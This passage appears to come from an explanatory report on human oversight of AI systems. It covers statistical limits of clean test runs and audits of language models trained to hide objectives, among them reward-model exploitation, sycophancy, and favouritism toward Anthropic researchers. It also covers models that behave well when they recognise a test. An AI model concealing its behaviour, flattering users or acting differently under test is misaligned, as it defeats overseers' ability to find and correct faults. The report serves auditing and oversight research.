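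These duties don't apply yet, because EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding university admissions. For AI built into certain regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028.

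Article 14 doesn't specify how to check that an overseer understands a system. Technical standards might, but by October 2026 Europe's standards bodies had published only one of those planned for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management.

Having overseers predict the system's output for new cases would be more informative than quizzing them on its mechanism. A quiz would be a poor check, since the people who did better on Rismani and colleagues' quiz caught no more errors. But overseers should also work through cases with planted errors, so an examiner can count how many they catch, because people can predict a model well and still miss its mistakes.

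### What a run of clean trials can show

Many overseers will rely on a simpler check, which is to try the system a number of times and see whether anything goes wrong. Suppose they run *n* independent trials and see no failure. If the system fails at a rate *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

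*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Each person in the hotel-review experiment saw the detector's output for about 225 inputs. If 225 independent trials of a system all went well, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or about 13,000 failures in a million uses. The table gives the exact bound for this and other numbers of trials, starting with the 16 examples that Hase and Bansal's participants studied. The last column shows how likely the trials are to reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

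| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate (%) | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 170,000 | 0.2 |
| 225 | 1.3 | 13,000 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 26 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 95 |

A system that passes 225 trials may have a failure rate far below the 1.3% bound, but the trials alone can't show that it does.

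The formula also requires independent trials, but edited versions of the same input are not independent. The 225 inputs in the hotel-review experiment came from only 30 reviews. If all the versions of a review tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is closer to 30, and the bound rises to about 10%.

Most importantly, the trials have to be a random sample of real use. Suppose 1% of the questions that customers ask a bank's chatbot are about the account of someone who has died, and the chatbot gets half of these wrong. It then fails on 0.5% of all questions. An overseer who doesn't think of this topic could ask 10,000 questions of their own without seeing a failure. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, but the true rate is about 17 times higher.

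An overseer who does think of the topic will probably see a failure within a few questions, so probes that the overseer chooses can be an efficient way to find faults that someone already suspects. But they don't measure how often the system fails in use, because that also depends on how often customers ask about the topic. To estimate that rate, the overseer would have to draw questions at random from the chatbot's records and check the answers.

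### Finding behaviour that a model conceals

An overseer who can only talk to a model may also miss faults that the model doesn't admit. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by training a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, which is a program that scores a model's answers during training. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

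Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report.

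The fourth team's failure is limited evidence about how much people can learn by talking to a model, since a different team might have succeeded with the same access. The team also lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from this exercise alone how much each contributed. But the teams were specialists looking for a hidden problem, and an ordinary overseer with no reason to suspect one is less likely to find it.

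In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI investigator instead of people. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or agreeing with users who are wrong. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The table shows its success rate with some of the tools.

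| What the investigator could use | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat, plus replies from a version adjusted internally to be more honest | 22.3 |
| Chat, plus 50 ready-made test conversations | 30.9 |
| Chat, plus a batch of replies whose opening words were chosen for the model | 51.6 |
| Chat, plus a batch of messages the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2 |
| Chat, plus a batch of texts the model continued outside the chat format | 58.0 |

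Chat worked well for finding behaviours that show up in ordinary replies. With chat alone, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

Some behaviours appear only in situations that a prober is unlikely to think of. For example, one group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with them. But when the models wrote the user's messages, they often invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

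The three best tools helped only when a second AI model wrote a varied batch of inputs for them. When the investigator wrote the inputs itself, it succeeded about 35% of the time with these tools, no better than with chat. It never used the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the second model's help. Choosing what to try therefore seems to have been much of the difficulty. But the batches also gave the investigator more outputs to look at, and no version of the experiment gave it a similarly varied batch of ordinary chat messages. The 50 ready-made conversations came closest, but they covered a fairly narrow range of situations.

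The investigator sometimes misread good evidence. Some models became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the investigator often mistook it for flattery and gave the wrong answer. Extra information could also be misleading. The models adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

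The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. The models an overseer meets in practice could be easier or harder than any of these.

The benchmark doesn't measure how well people would do, and a stronger AI investigator might have made better use of the tools. The task was also easier than real oversight in one respect, because the investigator was told there was a behaviour to find and could make ten guesses, whereas an overseer starts without knowing whether anything is hidden.

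### When a model recognises a test

Language models sometimes state that they are being tested, which suggests that they can recognise a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises one, the results of the trials may not hold in use.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 200 of an overseer's 225 trials. Only the other 25 are evidence about real use. If the model passes all 25, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 11%, compared with 1.3% for 225 informative trials. The overseer usually can't tell which trials the model recognised, so they usually can't calculate the correct bound. Requests copied from real use may be harder for a model to recognise as tests, which is another reason to prefer them to invented ones.

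### Stronger models are more consistent

The 3/*n* formula assumes nothing about how a system's answers relate to each other. If a model follows a consistent rule, people could use a few answers to predict how it will respond to questions nobody has tried. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that more capable models are more consistent in this sense.

Each model answered questions about 500 cases in each of three settings. In one, it considered whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. In another, it read a transcript of a Werewolf game and had to work out whether a certain player was secretly the werewolf. In the third, it forecast the results of social science experiments. There were 16 questions about every case. For three of them, the model estimated how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease, and for the other 13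 it made a yes-or-no decision.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model with a single number *z* for each case, between 0 and 1, which represents the language model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision,

logit(probability of "yes") = *α* + *β* × logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) = ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)), and *α* and *β* depend on the question. The language model is more likely to say yes than no once *z* passes a threshold, and a larger *β* makes the switch sharper. To predict an answer, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the language model's answers to other questions about the same case.

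For the most capable models, these predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of answers in the right order, where guessing would get 50% right. They also stayed accurate when the statistical model had not been trained on that setting or that way of wording the decision. Weaker models were much harder to predict. A single question was often enough, since the probability the best models stated gave more than 90% of the predictive benefit of all their other answers combined.

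The stronger models were also less sensitive to wording. Suppose a missed case of kidney disease is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary test. Someone who wants to minimise the expected harm should order the test when the probability of disease is above

1 / (*r* + 1)

With *r* = 4, the threshold is 20%, the same as for a bet that wins four points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in this comparison, came close to using the correct threshold however the researchers worded the problem. Weaker models often required a higher probability before betting.

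An overseer could apply this rule without any statistics. If GPT-5.6 Terra puts a patient's chance of disease at 25%, the overseer can expect it to order the test when a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary test, but not when it is only twice as bad, because the threshold is then 33%. A stated probability is also easier to apply to a new decision than a self-explanation, which may not address what has changed.

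No people took part, however, so nobody knows whether overseers would find the rule or use it correctly. The statistical model learned from 16 answers to each of about 320 cases per setting, far more than a person would study. Its success in unfamiliar settings is encouraging because it suggests an overseer wouldn't have to learn a new rule for each one.

A bigger limitation is that every prediction started from the language model's own answers about the same case. The method can predict a model's decision about a patient once the model has stated a probability, but not what probability the model will state for the next patient. An overseer who can ask for the probability can usually ask for the decision too.

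The probability may also change from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two other models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times and then state a probability. About half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written before stating the probability. Answers from one conversation still helped predict decisions in another, but usually less well than answers from the same conversation.

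All the questions concerned a single decision about something either true or false, and the models had no obvious incentive to conceal anything. A model can answer consistently and still hide a behaviour. For example, the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers could have answered all 16 questions consistently for anyone else.

Consistency is also weak evidence about rare faults. Smolin and Wilder tested their predictions on about 100 cases per setting, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases would have about a 1% chance of appearing among those 100.
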